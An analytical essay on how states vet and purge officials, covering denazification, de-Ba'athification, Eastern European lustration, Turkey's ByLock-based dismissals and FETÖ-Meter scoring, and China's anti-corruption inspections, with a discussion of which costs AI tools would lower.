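In April 1951 the West German parliament passed a law, with no votes against and two abstentions, that gave dismissed officials a legal claim to re-employment unless a tribunal had placed them in the top two groups. Even former members of the Gestapo, the secret police, could use it. People joked at the time that "the 131ers", named after the article of the constitution behind the law, were lapping "the 45ers". Germany's highest court later held that officials whom the occupiers had dismissed as Nazi activists had only been suspended, and so could claim seniority and pension rights for the years they had been out of office. Most of them were already back in office by then, according to JTA's *German Court Rules on Reinstatement of Dismissed Nazi Officials*.

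The state of Schleswig-Holstein went further in 1952, when it let officials paste over incriminating passages in personnel files or remove the pages. Godau-Schüttke and most other historians of the subject consider the whole programme a failure in the judiciary.

Dack disputes that verdict for denazification as a whole. He argues that the questionnaire permanently disrupted many Nazis' careers and made millions of people account for their choices and practice presenting themselves as non-Nazis. He thinks the real test is whether Nazism became taboo. That is a fair way to judge an attempt to change a society, but it is hard to say how much of the change came from the questionnaire. Denazification mostly kept individuals out of the civil service for only a few years.

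### Iraq: four tiers of party rank

The Americans used an even simpler rule in Iraq. Paul Bremer, who headed the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government, issued *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* on May 16, 2003, as his first formal act. The order removed anyone in the top four ranks of the Ba'ath Party, Saddam Hussein's ruling party, from public jobs and barred them from returning. It also removed full members of any rank from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities, hospitals and other state bodies. A week later Bremer disbanded the army.

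Rank was easy to apply because a clerk needed only a membership list. But it measured only how far someone had risen in the party, and many Iraqis had to rise in the party to rise at work. A headteacher at the fourth tier might have done little beyond attending meetings, and a brutal prison guard might have held no party rank. The fourth tier was also much larger than those above it, so the choice of cut-off largely determined how many people lost their jobs. Britain's Iraq Inquiry concluded that stopping at the third tier could have been far less damaging to Iraq's recovery and political stability.

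Nobody knows how many people the policy removed. Estimates range from about 20,000 to 100,000. Miranda Sissons and Abdulrazzaq Al-Saiedi had unusual access to the staff and papers of the Iraqi commission that ran the process, but their study for the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), *A Bitter Legacy*, still has "many frustrating gaps", which ICTJ (2013) blames on the conflict in Iraq.

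The occupation authorities soon had to make exceptions. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the grounds for exemption in the memorandum that implemented the order included being indispensable to important Coalition interests, having the respect of subordinates, and having joined the party "to hold his job or support his family". That last ground probably applied to a great many members, and testing it meant assessing people individually, which the rule had been designed to avoid. Some commanders apparently preferred to bend the rule. In June 2003 a senior British official reported that a general in the south thought he could "work quietly" to get the flexibility he needed without directly challenging US policy. If he succeeded, an official's chances of keeping a job depended partly on which army ran the province.

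In December 2003 Bremer handed de-Ba'athification to the Iraqi Governing Council, a group of Iraqi politicians the occupation had appointed (Coalition Provisional Authority, *De-Ba'athification*, 2003). Many members had been Saddam's enemies, and their parties would soon compete for votes with people the process could exclude. According to the Middle East Institute, Sunni leaders wanted to abolish or reform it, while Shi'i Islamist factions fiercely resisted any loosening. Under American pressure, parliament passed the Accountability and Justice Law in 2008. The law let most fourth-tier Ba'ath members return to work or draw a pension but kept higher ranks out. Two years later the commission barred some 500 candidates from a parliamentary election. ICTJ concludes that governments should "design a vetting program, not a purge".

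### Eastern Europe: the secret police's own files

The new governments of Eastern Europe had the secret police's records of who had worked for them, which the occupiers of Iraq mostly lacked. Lustration means checking officials against a former regime's records and barring or exposing those who served it. *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (Horne, 2024) explains that in most countries it covered employment by or collaboration with the secret police, high rank in the communist party, or both.

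Under Czechoslovakia's 1991 law, people who held or wanted certain senior public posts needed a certificate from the Interior Ministry, which searched the old registers for their names. Anyone it found in a listed category could not hold such a post. Poland's 1997 law instead required officials to declare whether they had knowingly collaborated, and punished only those who lied. Officials who admitted collaborating could legally stay in office, though voters or superiors might object. The Polish state had less information to gather at first, because officials supplied it themselves. But when the state suspected a lie, it had to prove it in court, often using the same kind of files.

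Those files recorded what secret-police officers had told their superiors. An officer under pressure to recruit had a reason to exaggerate, and might register someone who had agreed to nothing. Czechoslovakia's constitutional court accepted part of this objection in 1992, when it struck out the category of people registered only as candidates for collaboration. Officers also destroyed many files as the regimes fell, so a clean certificate could mean that nobody had informed or that somebody had found a shredder in time. (Germany had much fuller records on East Germany's informers.)

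The political scientist Roman David distinguishes three systems for dealing with tainted officials: dismissal, exposure and confession. The Czech Republic relied mainly on dismissal, Hungary on exposure and Poland on confession. *Lustration systems and trust* (Choi and David, 2012) reports an experiment within nationwide surveys in the three countries. The researchers gave respondents a scenario and varied how the government dealt with an official from the old regime. Dismissal and confession both raised trust in government and in the official, while exposure lowered trust in the official. David's book on the same countries, *Lustration and transitional justice* (2011), argues that systems that exclude people may build trust at the expense of reconciliation, while inclusive ones may achieve both.

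This is good evidence that people can regain some trust in the state without seeing an official dismissed. It is weaker evidence about real programmes, which take years and in which parties fight over individual names. *Trust in Government and Government Effectiveness*, a study of lustration and truth commissions, found that only early lustration was clearly associated with trust in government. More extensive programmes were associated with more effective government, but countries able to run them may already have had better governments.

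### When vetting turns into a purge

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2007), a German political foundation, argues for vetting on the grounds that a new democracy loses credibility, above all with the dictatorship's victims, if perpetrators keep their posts. Investigators in this kind of vetting ask about past service to a regime that has ended, so the relevant facts are mostly fixed and an official can in principle disprove a false allegation. An incumbent who purges officials is instead trying to predict whom they will support next year.

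The distinction depends on individual conduct, however, which mass vetting often ignores. The automatic removal of party members in Germany and Iraq was itself a purge. The nature of the Nazi and Ba'athist regimes may have justified it, but a government can make the same argument about any predecessor it dislikes.

After protesters drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in 2014, Ukraine's parliament passed a lustration law that barred people from the civil service for ten years if they had held certain senior posts for at least a year during his presidency. Yanukovych's government was corrupt and had used violence against protesters, but he had won an election in 2010, so the law punished some career officials for doing their job.

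In *Polyakh and Others v. Ukraine* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Ukraine had violated five dismissed civil servants' right to respect for private life. Three of them had lost their posts merely for staying in office under Yanukovych, without any review of what they had done there. The court accepted that a state may reform its civil service after such a period, but it objected to a severe penalty based on something close to collective responsibility. It also noted that Ukraine's law was much broader than the lustration programmes of other European countries, which had mostly dealt with people who had worked for totalitarian regimes.

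### Which costs AI would lower

All these programmes faced a trade-off between categorical rules and individual hearings. A categorical rule costs little per person and applies to everyone in the same way, but it catches many people who did nothing wrong. Hearings can separate these people from the guilty, but only if a government can pay for enough hearings and find honest people to run them.

In the American zone, clearing people on the basis of their registration forms took far less work than trying them. In March 1947 German staff cleared 697,532 people as not chargeable, largely by sorting these forms, while the tribunals completed 28,396 trials. A large language model could speed up the paperwork by comparing forms with captured membership lists, translating attachments and drafting charges. It might also detect patterns that no clerk had time to look for, such as a priest vouching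 for two hundred former party members in the same words.

But sorting the forms was already faster than trying the cases. OMGUS blamed the slow trials on a shortage of clerical staff, part-time assessors' limited hours, and a lack of transport, materials and even light. AI would have helped with the clerical work and perhaps saved the assessors some reading. It would not have brought the worst offenders to trial sooner, because the tribunals already knew which cases they were supposed to take first. If easier screening had led prosecutors to charge more people, the backlog would have grown, increasing the pressure for another amnesty.

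Party membership lists in Iraq did not record how individual members had behaved. Reading more documents could help only where someone had written that down. The secret-police files of Eastern Europe come closer to such a record, and an AI model could summarise a thousand of them in an afternoon. But if an officer had falsely recorded recruiting an informer, the summary would probably repeat the false claim.

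AI could also make a categorical purge look like a series of individual decisions. After *Polyakh*, a European government that wants to dismiss thousands of officials has a reason to produce a separate assessment of each one, and a language model could write them at almost no cost. This is conjecture, but it would take no new technology. The assessments might cite real details from each official's file and still all reach the conclusion the model was instructed to reach. In a proper hearing, the official can present witnesses or documents that are missing from the file, and someone has to take the time to hear them.

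## Turkey's purge by app data and scoring spreadsheet

After the coup attempt of July 15, 2016, the Turkish government dismissed most of the officials it purged by publishing their names in lists, without assessing them individually. More than 250 people died in the attempt, and the government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in Pennsylvania whose movement ran thousands of schools and other educational institutions. By the military's count, about 8,650 soldiers took part. But the government wanted to remove the movement's members from the whole state, including the many who had taken no part in the coup attempt. Members usually did not disclose their membership, so officials had to infer it.

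### Dismissal by annex

The government declared a state of emergency on July 20, 2016, and the cabinet issued decrees under it for two years. Dismissal decrees had a general text with lists of names attached. Decree 672, issued on September 1, 2016, removed 50,875 civil servants, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). More than half of them worked for the education ministry, mostly as teachers. The stated ground was that the people listed belonged to, or had links with, terrorist organisations or other groups that the National Security Council considered a threat. The decree gave no reason for any individual dismissal. "We made an appeal without knowing exactly what we were appealing against", one dismissed teacher says in Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2018).

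The emergency decrees removed 125,678 people from public service by list, and ministries and other bodies dismissed more by individual decision. Five Turkish legal scholars put the share dismissed by list at about 82%, which would make the total roughly 153,000. Their opinion appears in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup dismissals amounted to punishment without due process, legal scholars say* (2026). The centre is an exile group close to the Gülen movement, and the scholars wrote at the request of a lawyer for one of the dismissed. Still, they make a good point that the government already had a procedure for individual decisions, with direct access to the courts, and mostly chose not to use it.

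Few people got their jobs back through the special appeals commission. The journalist Sevencan reported that by October 2, 2020, it had accepted 12,680 applications and rejected 97,570, with 16,050 pending. A small number of the accepted applications led to closed institutions reopening, not to anyone being reinstated.

Yeni Asır's *FETÖ ile mücadelede 10 yıl* (2026) reports the Justice Ministry's ten-year total of 720,580 people subjected to legal proceedings over the movement. Courts had convicted about 127,000 of them, according to the Turkish news report *Adalet Bakanlığı 10 yıllık FETÖ bilançosunu açıkladı*.

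The decrees contained no explanation of how officials had chosen the names. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) lists eleven criteria, drawing on a Council of Europe opinion and a Turkish Justice Ministry memorandum. They include using the messaging app ByLock, depositing money in Bank Asya (a bank linked to the movement), sending children to certain schools, visiting certain websites, and information from colleagues or neighbours.

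Much of this was legal at the time. On July 23, 2016, Decree 667 closed 1,125 associations and 19 trade unions, and officials then treated past membership in them as a sign of disloyalty. The appeals commission, set up later, did not consider association membership or a newspaper subscription enough on its own to reject an appeal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Some 95 percent of OHAL applications concluded*.

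### How ByLock data became a list of names

ByLock was available on Google's app store from early 2014 to early 2016. New users chose a username and password and gave no name, phone number or email address. To write to somebody, users had to know that person's code.

In early 2016 Turkey's intelligence agency, the MİT, gained access to the app's server in Lithuania. It has said only that it used its own technical methods. It found 215,092 registered accounts, recovered about 17 million messages and decrypted 15 million of them.

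The agency then had to identify the account holders. About 40,000 were easy to identify, according to Boston Review, because they had used their real names or identified themselves in messages. For the rest, investigators used the internet traffic records that Turkish law requires providers to keep. The MİT found nine IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) that the server had used. It searched the records for Turkish addresses that had contacted any of the nine, and matched those to mobile and home internet subscribers.

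The government told the European Court of Human Rights that from May 2016 the agency shared ByLock data with the police and other "relevant institutions". The agency gave Ankara's chief prosecutor a first list of users that December and a longer one, with 129,862 entries, in March 2017. Police in the provinces sent local prosecutors reports that gave a suspect's phone number, ByLock user number and a colour (blue, orange or red). The report from the city of Kayseri did not explain the colours, but the prosecutor there took orange to describe how heavily a person had used the app.

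*ByLock Prosecutions and the Right to Fair Trial in Turkey* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2024) estimates that the state has purged or arrested over 90,000 people for alleged use of ByLock.

### Where the errors entered

An expert report for the Turkish authorities later clarified that the figure of 215,092 counts registrations, so one person could account for several. The traffic records could show that a phone line had reached the server, but not who was holding the phone or what that person did there. Providers also let many customers share one public IP address, so matching a connection to the right customer depended on an accurate record of who was using the address at that moment.

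The records were also incomplete. In November 2014 ByLock's administrator blocked some ranges of Turkish IP addresses, which led users in Turkey to connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide where a connection comes from. After that, investigators could trace a user only when the VPN briefly failed. The method was therefore worst at finding careful users, whom the state presumably most wanted to find. Defendants also complained that the MİT's successive lists did not match and that nobody had explained why names had disappeared between versions.

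The largest known error came to light through the case of Emre İper, an accountant at Cumhuriyet, a secular newspaper with no sympathy for Gülen. Prosecutors had traffic records showing that his phone had contacted the ByLock server. In autumn 2017 Tuncay Beşikçi, a forensics expert who had often worked for Turkish prosecutors, examined the phone and found no trace of ByLock. He found a music app called Freezy Music, which contained a line of code that contacted the same server. Its developers, a group called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain"), had put that line into about a dozen other apps, including one that calculated prayer times.

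In late December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office announced that 11,480 phone numbers had connected to ByLock's server without their users' knowledge, according to Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper. The authorities removed these numbers from the list, a cut equal to about one in eleven of the March entries. The office said the movement's own programmers had built the Mor Beyin apps to hide real users among innocent ones. Beşikçi agreed, having found similarities between the apps' code and ByLock's.

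Mustafa Yaman, a lawyer in Istanbul, was among those detained. He belonged to an Islamist party that had criticised Gülen for years, and he told Boston Review that he had never heard of ByLock. The evidence against him was that his phone had contacted ByLock's server 178 times. He spent nearly six months in custody and missed his son's wedding.

Beşikçi says a prosecutor in Ankara had worked out the connection more than a year earlier but was too frightened to tell anyone. If that's right, the state had the information it needed to correct the list while still arresting people named on it.

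The 11,480 may not be all of them. In 2018 Beşikçi was trying to clear about 20,000 more people. A later expert report for the authorities says specialists can tell accidental connections from real ones in the traffic records, but an expert hired by one defendant found that the connections in that defendant's records could have been either.

### The case that ByLock served one organisation

Even a perfect list of ByLock users would have included non-members if any of them used the app. The Turkish authorities say only members used it, and their case is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge.

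According to the MİT, almost all of the decrypted messages concerned the movement's business and used its jargon. The app had no advertising, and hardly anyone searched for it on Google between September 2014 and February 2016. When it vanished from the app store, a British forensics firm working for Turkey's Justice Ministry could find no users complaining about it. Police identified 53 of the first 100 users, among them Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers. The man whose name was on the app's licence told police in 2021 that he had realised, with hindsight, that a friend had built it for the movement. (He was hoping for a lighter sentence.)

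Defence experts pointed out that anyone could download ByLock and that other apps commonly have features such as self-deleting messages. Fox-IT, a Dutch forensics company, found inconsistencies in the MİT's report that suggested somebody had altered results or screenshots. Defendants could not check the agency's reading of the messages because the courts refused them the raw data.

People in the movement probably built ByLock and probably accounted for most of its traffic. The claim that nobody else used it is much harder to support. Any two friends who swapped codes could write to each other, although police argued that outsiders could not have used the app because only the movement could supply the information needed. Police also reported that 5,922 of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret network in law enforcement were ByLock users. This is the share of suspected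 members who used the app, so it can't establish what share of the app's users were members. If some of the charges were based partly on ByLock use, the figure is also partly circular.

Turkey's top appeals court, the Court of Cassation, ruled in September 2017 that joining the ByLock network proved a link to the organisation, whatever the messages said. The Constitutional Court held in February 2026 that trial courts must also assess intent, according to *AYM'den ByLock davalarında tarihi adım* (2026).

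### The FETÖ-Meter

The armed forces combined evidence of ByLock use with much weaker clues. On September 11, 2016, a new unit in the navy's personnel department began scoring officers with a system that Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı built in Excel. It became known as the FETÖ-Meter, after the government's name for the movement, the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation. Yaycı calls it a "decision support program" and says he began working on the idea seven or eight years before the coup attempt.

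Yaycı said the unit needed only to send an institution a written request to get its data. Sixteen ministries and 25 other public bodies supplied records, including 19 million lines of banking data, and the unit processed the call and internet records of about a million phone numbers. Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018) reports that the system examined 810,000 people, including serving officers, retired officers and their relatives. The navy's commander had ordered this, but Turkut and Yıldız find no statute that allowed it.

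Accounts differ on how many criteria the system used. The scoring card that the pro-government journalist Nedim Şener published in 2018 has 58 main criteria, the state news agency counted 70, and Yaycı said there were 97, with about 290 sub-criteria. The system reportedly began with 29, so the counts may differ partly because criteria were added over time.

Each criterion that fitted an officer added points. The card called for monitoring an officer who scored below 1, a thorough investigation from 1, suspension or dismissal from 2, and dismissal from 3. These are some of the values that Turkut and Yıldız reproduce from it:

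| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.000 |
| Donating to a body later closed by decree | 3.000 |
| Conduct during the coup attempt, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.800–3.000 |
| Belonging to a union or association later closed by decree | 2.000 |
| A relative's dismissal by decree | 0.050–2.500 |
| A relative's donation to a closed body | 0.300–2.400 |
| A relative's use of ByLock | 0.500–2.000 |
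| Uneven grades in foreign-language exams | 0.800–1.500 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
| A NATO or other foreign posting | 0.100–0.300 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |
| Marriage after a short engagement or none | 0.050 |

Downloading an app could add more points to an officer's score than taking part in the coup. An officer with no tie to the movement could still reach the dismissal line of 3 points. For example, an officer whose brother had given money to a charity that the government later closed could receive up to 2.4 points, and excellent evaluations could add up to 0.6, for a total of exactly 3.

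Awarding points for good work had some logic. The government believed that the movement had stolen exam answers and used its influence to get its own people promoted, so high marks and a fast rise might be signs of that help. But able officers also have high marks and rise fast, so the card alone was not enough to distinguish them from officers the movement had helped.

Earlier purges also affected the scores. Each dismissal by decree could raise the score of the dismissed person's relatives in uniform, and even of an officer whose doctoral supervisor was on the list. An error in the ByLock data could therefore spread from the person with the prayer app to a cousin in the navy. The appeals commission had reason to distrust judging people by their relatives, since it accepted appeals from 1,594 people whose spouses' appeals it had rejected over alleged terrorist ties.

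### How well the scoring worked

Officials credit the system with identifying 4,500 suspects in the navy and 600 "secret imams", civilians who allegedly directed the movement's members in the military. They also say that some of the officers it flagged later cooperated and named others. These confessions are the best evidence for the system, but Turkish law offers shorter sentences in exchange for information, so innocent suspects also have a reason to confess. The figures of 4,500 and 600 count the people the system flagged, whether or not they belonged to the movement.

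Judging by the officials' own figures, the weaker criteria probably mattered a lot. The unit found 1,500 ByLock users among the million phone numbers. Even if all of them were among the 4,500 naval suspects, about two thirds of the suspects had no ByLock match of their own.

By April 2021 the armed forces had dismissed 21,650 people, and proceedings against another 3,157 were under way. Turkut and Yıldız attribute the military dismissals to the FETÖ-Meter "without exception". That is hard to believe, because according to Al-Monitor the navy was using it in March 2019 but the army was only about to start, and by then the emergency decrees alone had removed 13,682 military personnel.

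Their report rests largely on interviews with ten former naval officers, whom the researchers found through personal contacts and other interviewees. All ten had lost their posts, had moved to Europe as refugees or asylum seekers, and denied any link to the movement. One had worked in the scoring unit for three months and said its lists had clearly existed before the coup attempt, since some of the officers on them were dead. Such interviews can show what the process was like for the people it hit, but they can't show how often the system was wrong, because all ten say they were innocent.

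Some interviewees also treat their absence from Turkey on the night of the coup as a sign that the lists already existed. They may be right, but the state was looking for members of the movement, and a member could have been at sea or in an embassy that night. The evidence for the points and thresholds is stronger because it comes from a journalist sympathetic to the government, and Yaycı himself confirmed that the card was genuine.

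The unit's staffing raises further doubts. Daily Sabah describes its members as officers jailed in earlier trials that the government now blames on the movement, and Turkut and Yıldız give a similar account. They may have known a lot about how the movement operated, but they also had a personal grievance and were deciding which of their colleagues looked suspicious.

### One teacher's file

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri. He joined a teachers' union in 2014 and left it in June 2016, a month before the coup attempt. He also belonged to a local educators' association and had an account at Bank Asya, which he said he had opened to receive pay for a school project.

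The authorities suspended him on July 22, 2016, and the decree that closed his union and his association came into force the next day. The authorities dismissed him on July 27. The European Court of Human Rights gives Decree 672 as the basis for the dismissal, although the government did not promulgate that decree until September 1.

On July 29, two days after the dismissal, the Kayseri prosecutor asked the police to find out whether the city's dismissed teachers had links to the movement. On August 18 an anonymous caller told the police that Yalçınkaya was a member. On September 5 the police reported on 147 dismissed teachers and identified him as a ByLock user, without saying how they knew. They arrested him the next day. His bank records reached the prosecutor in November, and official confirmation of his memberships came in December.

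In the file, Yalçınkaya's dismissal came before the evidence against him. The state may still have had evidence in July, since the intelligence agency had been sharing ByLock data since May and somebody in Ankara may already have seen his name. But the prosecutor building the case apparently did not know why the teachers had lost their jobs. The indictment then listed the dismissal as evidence that Yalçınkaya belonged to a terrorist organisation.

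A court convicted him at the first hearing, in March 2017, and sentenced him to six years and three months. The European court later found that the conviction violated his rights.

The ByLock evidence against him was inconsistent. The police gave October 3, 2015 as the date of his first connection, and the courts accepted it. But a court-appointed expert had found that his line contacted the server 380 times on six days between August 2014 and January 2015. The police never found the phone involved. In October 2020, nearly two years after the Court of Cassation had upheld the conviction, they produced a report on the account's contents. Its owner had six contacts and had sent one message, "Hello, I am Yüksel Yalçınkaya", to a teacher in June 2015. He had received one message, "Hello teacher", from a different teacher in February 2016. The account had also received group emails that praised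 the movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government.

If the record is genuine, the message counts heavily against Yalçınkaya's claim that he never used ByLock. The account suggests that he was on friendly terms with people in the movement, but it contains little evidence that he took orders from an armed organisation, which is what membership meant in Turkish law.

### What AI would have added

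None of this required modern AI. Investigators found ByLock users by matching one set of records against another, and the navy added up points in a spreadsheet. The card is a checklist with a points value or range beside each item, though Michael Kirby, a former Australian judge who wrote the foreword to the FETÖ-Meter report, describes the system as artificial intelligence.

Reading was the slowest step, and at the end of 2017 the authorities were still working through millions of decrypted messages. The appeals commission had to classify and archive 482,000 personnel, court and other files before it could use them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Report on state of emergency moves released* (2019). A large language model could have summarised the messages of every ByLock account within days. The summaries would have shown immediately that Yalçınkaya's account held two greetings and some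 forwarded emails, which took the police four years to establish. A government that wanted to spare marginal users could have used such summaries, but Turkey's courts had ruled that the content did not matter, so the police had little reason to hurry.

AI would also have done little to help the people with the music and prayer apps. Their phones really had contacted the server, and a model could not have determined why from the same traffic records. Beşikçi found the reason by examining an innocent man's phone.

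A government in Turkey's position today would more likely use AI to search for new grounds for suspicion. The FETÖ-Meter mostly used facts that fit in a spreadsheet column, such as a grade, a bank balance or a date of divorce. A language model could turn an officer's emails, social media posts and written evaluations into further columns. The navy could also train a classifier on the officers it had already dismissed, but the classifier would reproduce the scoring unit's suspicion of good officers. Anyone who reads Şener's book can see that a brother's donation was worth up to 2.4 points and object to it, but a trained classifier may contain no explicit rule of that kind to object to.

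## China's anti-corruption inspections and selective enforcement

The Turkish government had to infer who belonged to a secretive movement. The Chinese Communist Party usually removes officials for corruption, which tends to leave evidence such as bank transfers and property deeds. But an anti-corruption campaign can still work as a purge if the leadership chooses whom to investigate based on their loyalties. Xi Jinping started the current campaign soon after he became party leader in November 2012.

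### From a tip to expulsion

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection enforces the party's rules on its members. In 2018 China added the National Supervision Commission, which covers all public employees, including those outside the party. The two are one organisation with a party name and a state name (Cowhig, 2026, *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*). Provinces, cities and counties have their own commissions. The central authorities also send inspection teams to provinces, ministries and state companies to look for corruption and for failures to carry out the leadership's policies.

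A case begins with a lead, such as a letter from the public, an inspection team's finding or a mismatch between two databases. Staff may drop the lead, ask the official for an explanation or make discreet inquiries. If they find enough evidence, the commission's leaders approve a formal case. In serious cases investigators can then detain the official under *liuzhi*, which replaced *shuanggui*, a form of party detention outside the legal system. Officials held under *shuanggui* disappeared from view, with no access to family, colleagues or a lawyer (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018, *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*). A 2018 law gave detention a legal basis and a time limit, but people in *liuzhi* still have no right to see a lawyer.

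The party normally expels the official before prosecutors take over the case, so the official's career ends well before any judge sees the evidence. By then the outcome is rarely in doubt. Lorentzen and Lu found no investigation announced in the campaign's first three years that ended in dropped charges or exoneration.

Local party leaders have strongly influenced whom the discipline commissions pursue. *Weapons of the Powerful* (Zhu and Zhang 2016) describes how party committees controlled the pay and promotions of discipline staff at their own level. The central commission had only about 2,000 employees and concentrated on high-ranking officials. Xi has since given it more power and staff, which presumably leaves local leaders less room to protect their friends.

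### How many people the campaign reaches

In 2025 the commissions opened 1.012 million cases and disciplined 983,000 people. Li Xi, who heads the central commission, gave these figures in a work report that the newsletter *清风物语* (2026) reprinted. Investigators held 47,000 people in *liuzhi*, and 26,000 people turned themselves in. The commissions also opened 4,119 cases against their own staff. In 2024 they had disciplined 889,000 people, according to Cao (2026), in *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*.

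The newest figures, for January to September 2026, come from the Xinhua report *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人* (Dong and Sun, 2026). The commissions received 3.5 million petitions and reports, 847,000 of which accused somebody of wrongdoing. They dealt with 2.1 million leads, opened 800,000 cases and disciplined 680,000 people.

There are three different counts of senior officials investigated in 2025. The central commission investigated 181 "centrally managed" officials, a category based on who controls their appointment. It also reported cases against 115 officials of provincial or ministerial rank and above, 42 more than in 2024. China Daily (2026) reported the lowest count, 65, based on the investigations on the commission's website. In the first nine months of 2026, the commissions opened cases against 73 officials of provincial or ministerial rank and disciplined 105, some of whom must have come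 under investigation earlier.

Most of the campaign does not look like a purge. Nearly 70% of the people disciplined in 2026 were villagers, company employees and others who were not officials. About half of the measures the commissions took were of the mildest kind, such as a warning talk, and only 4% were in the gravest category, for suspected crimes. Few cases reach a court. Prosecutors charged just over 26,000 people with duty-related crimes in the first eleven months of 2025, about 3% of the number disciplined, according to China Daily's *China maintains high-pressure anti-graft drive, sees rising prosecutions in 2025* (2026). If the campaign serves as a purge, it probably does so among the few thousand officials senior enough to matter to the leadership.

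### How true charges can serve a purge

Suppose a province has 10,000 officials, and 8,000 of them have broken a rule they could be fired for breaking. The discipline commission can handle 300 cases a year. A new party secretary has just arrived, and 1,000 of the officials owe their careers to the previous one. These 1,000 are no more or less corrupt than their colleagues, so 800 of them have broken such a rule.

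If the commission picked its 300 cases at random from the rule-breakers, about 30 would come from the previous secretary's group. But the new secretary could tell it to take all 300 from that group, which would then lose 30% of its members in a year. Every charge would be true, so a judge who checked the files one by one would find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, someone would have to compare those cases with the 7,700 rule-breakers whom the commission left alone.

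Selective enforcement works only if rule-breaking is common. If just 2% of officials had broken a rule, the secretary would find about 20 offenders in the rival group and would then have to stop or invent charges. Nobody knows the share in China, but the rules are broad enough to catch many officials. In the period Zhu and Zhang studied, a case could involve as little as 5,000 yuan, or misconduct such as adultery. Investigators typically caught officials five to eight years after their first offence, so there were always many old offences to choose from.

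Zhu and Zhang cite the political scientist Susan Shirk, who observed that when superiors can charge anyone at will, officials treat not being charged as a favour and repay it with political support. The secretary in the example would remove 300 people and also gain influence over the thousands of others whom the commission left alone.

### Do personal ties protect officials?

Zhu and Zhang tested whether factional rivalry drives investigations, using data on China's provinces from 1996 to 2012, before Xi took power. They counted the officials at county level and above whom provincial prosecutors investigated each year. They also classified each handover between party secretaries by faction, counting a secretary as tied to a top leader if the two shared a birthplace, school or workplace. When a secretary with a powerful patron in Beijing took over from one with a rival patron, the number of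 officials investigated each year rose by 13 to 17, or 15–20% of the average. Handovers within one faction had no such effect and may have reduced the number.

The timing also fits the theory. Investigations didn't rise before the handover, and the clear increase began in the third year, when a new secretary would have had time to gain control of the local agencies. The effect nearly vanished for secretaries who had already worked in the province for a long time and had their own networks. The study shows that rivalry brings more investigations, but it doesn't identify whose allies the targets were, so the conclusion that they were the predecessor's is an inference.

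Lorentzen and Lu checked which of the 322 people who sat on provincial party standing committees in 2012 had come under investigation by late 2015. Forty-one had a potential tie to Xi through home province, school or workplace. None of them was investigated, while 27 of the other 281 were. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Ties to the other six members of the party's top committee gave no clear protection.

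This evidence is suggestive, but the numbers are small. At the rate for everyone else, about four of Xi's 41 contacts would have fallen, and even one case would have made the pattern statistically unremarkable. Xi's associates might also have been cleaner than average. Lorentzen and Lu doubt this because of reports about the wealth of Xi's family, though they concede that a study of land sales gives the idea some support. Any protection has since had limits. In 2025 the party expelled generals whom many observers had considered Xi's protégés.

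The same paper contains some of the best evidence that the campaign targets real corruption. In 2012 the World Bank had asked 2,700 private firms in 23 cities how far corruption, the courts and permits hindered their business. More officials later fell in the cities where firms had complained more. Officials who had been promoted without obvious justification, despite weak local growth and no fast-track experience, were also more likely to be investigated. Investigators caught few followers of Bo Xilai, Xi's strongest rival, though they would presumably have pursued them if Xi had mainly wanted to destroy Bo. The largest network of fallen officials centred on three other leaders. In the provinces where those three had the most influence, but not in the rest of China, officials in corrupt surroundings had been more likely to win promotion.

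Lorentzen and Lu conclude that the campaign both fought corruption and consolidated power, and their evidence supports this. A leader does both when he investigates corrupt officials but spares his friends. *Decline of Factions* calls the campaign a "broad purge" and argues that officials below the top cannot reliably tell which purpose will decide their own case.

### Matching one record against another

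Investigators can find many offences by comparing different offices' databases. In Ningbo, Zhejiang province, a village official drew a government subsidy for his post while also collecting more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. Each payment looked proper in its own records, and the conflict appeared only when a program compared the two, according to the commentator Ma (2026), in *用AI查贪官*. *织密医保基金防护网* (2026), in 中国纪检监察报, describes how the commission in Tai'an compares public health insurance claims with traffic accident insurance to find people who claimed twice. Investigators can check company records in a similar way. In Wuhan, a firm with only a few employees and no building crew had won repair work on 116 housing estates. An office could also check an official's flights against approved leave.

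The best-known early system was "Zero Trust", which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with party discipline bodies. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, a 2019 South China Morning Post article by Chen, reported that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials in 30 counties and cities since 2012. It drew on more than 150 databases and mapped officials' relationships. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bought a car or bid for a government contract, the program calculated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if it passed a set threshold. Discipline officers had trained the system by labelling suspicious entries by hand.

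The 8,721 figure averages roughly 40 people a year in each place. It can't show how accurate the system was without the number of false alerts. Most of those caught kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. One of the researchers admitted that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, and an official in Ningxiang said his office always checked the results.

At least three localities in Hunan province switched the system off. The headline suggested that it had been too efficient, but the local governments did not respond to questions, and a researcher said only that they might "not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Chen also reported that some officials objected because no law or regulation authorised a computer to search such sensitive databases. Both explanations could be true, since an official with something to hide could also raise a sound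 legal objection.

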